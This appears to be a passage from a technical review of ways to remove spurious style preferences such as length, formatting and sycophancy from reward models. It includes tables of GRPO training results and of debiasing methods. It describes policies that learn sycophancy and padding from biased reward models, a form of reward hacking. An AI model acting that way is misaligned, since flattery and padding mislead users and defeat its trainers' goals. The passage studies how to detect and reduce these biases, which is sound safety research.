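These benchmarks can't show whether an edit removed a preference or reversed it. If the wrong answer always has the favoured style, a reward model that penalises that style will score better than one that ignores it, as happened when Skywork scored 82% on the hard set in Sun and colleagues' failed experiment. The limit on lost accuracy provides some protection, but results on matching easy and normal sets would be more convincing.

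Liu, Miao and colleagues also trained two small policies with GRPO, using an edited and an unedited reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results:

| Policy and reward model | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B, unedited | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
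| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unedited | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The edited reward model kept most or all of the gain in quality with much less padding. The fall in sycophancy may not conflict with the finding that a preference for agreement is hard to correct linearly, because the scores don't show whether the policies also became less willing to agree with users who were right.

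### What each method has to be told

Most of these methods work only on a bias that someone has already identified:

| Method | What the developer has to provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | Comparisons on many different prompts | Misses styles that depend on the prompt, such as agreement |
| ODIN | The length of each training answer | Can leave a length bias within each prompt |
| Post-hoc correction | The length of each scored answer | Subtracts credit that longer answers deserve |
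| Difference-of-means projection | Example answers with and without the feature | Removes useful information in the same direction |
| SteerRM | Formatted and plain pairs, and a suitable autoencoder | Features from one reward model can harm another |
| BiasReducer | A list of attributes, with rewritten examples | Cannot correct an attribute missing from the list |

Yang and colleagues propose CausalRM, a method that doesn't need the bias to be named. It splits the hidden state into two parts and computes the reward from the first part only. A second network tries to predict people's preferences from the other part, while training changes the representation to make that prediction fail. Another term in the training loss ensures that the two parts together still contain the original information, so features that don't help to predict preferences should end up in the second part. The researchers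 report that the reward models are more accurate and less sensitive to length and sycophancy, on both maths and dialogue.

It is less clear why this should remove a style that does predict preferences. If bulleted answers usually win, bullet points help predict the winner, so the training objective pushes information about them into the part that determines the reward. A penalty on the amount of information in that part may exclude weak or redundant signals, but the comparisons don't distinguish a strong spurious signal from a real one. Chen and colleagues cite a general result that such factors can't be separated without supervision unless one makes assumptions about the model and the data.

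CausalRM also doesn't list the biases it removes, so a developer can't check whether they were actually biases. BiasReducer does report which attributes affect the scores, but only from its predefined list. To find a bias that nobody has named, a developer could compare a policy's answers from early and late in training, as the monitoring agent in Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments did. This comparison can reveal a new pattern only after it has begun to appear in the policy's answers.

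Sparse autoencoders might reveal a style preference earlier. Liu, Miao and colleagues mention SARM, a method that uses sparse features to explain a reward model's decisions. A developer could list the features that raise scores the most and read the answers that activate them, without deciding beforehand what to look for. Some features would represent good explanations and others bullet points, so a person would still have to judge which ones should raise the score.
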